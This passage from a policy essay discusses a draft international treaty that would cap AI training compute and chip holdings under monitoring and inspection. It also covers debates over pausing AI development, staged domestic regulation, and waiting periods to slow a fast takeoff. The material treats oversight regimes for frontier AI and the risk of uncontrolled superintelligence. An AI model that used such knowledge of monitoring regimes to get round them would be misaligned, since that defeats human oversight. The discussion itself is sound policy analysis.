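The argument is weaker for people who favour other kinds of regulation. Barnett accepts that rules based on liability or on companies' own reports need much less control over chips, though they give less assurance.

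### A treaty that covers everyone

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an example of comprehensive restraint, would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI.

Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small firms. Governments would also restrict research that made AI generally more capable, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions, and members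 would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if milder pressure failed.

The MIRI team acknowledges that the treaty would give up benefits from AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian power. It also says the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz replies that these are separate objections, and asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The answer matters because feasibility can change. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A serious AI accident might make leaders willing to accept similar inspections, but it could also make them more eager to have the strongest AI themselves.

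The draft treaty includes a staged version, so it need not all come at once. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put international coordination before serious domestic rules in its "AI 2040" plan. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* said that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation instead. American inspectors would then have practice at monitoring data centres before they had to do it in China, and American companies' experience with evaluators could also help.

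### How long these routes take

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described political institutions as very slow, and the record supports him. It took 27 months to get from the first safety framework to SB 53 coming into force, and that law requires little more than companies were already doing. The three nuclear powers took nearly five years to get from the start of their testing moratorium to the 1963 test ban. Trump and Xi moved much faster in September, but they agreed only to set up a channel.

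None of these routes could be completed after a fast takeoff began. A waiting period might change that. In the earlier example, a 75-day wait stretched ten generations of models from eight months to more than two and a half years, which would leave time to pass another law like SB 53. But the wait slows the whole field only if every leading developer observes it. That probably requires a law, so Congress would have to pass one before the takeoff for the wait to help.

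Legislators can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who may act. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could extend the wait without asking Congress again. It could do so within days if evaluators already inside the companies were allowed to tell it what they saw.
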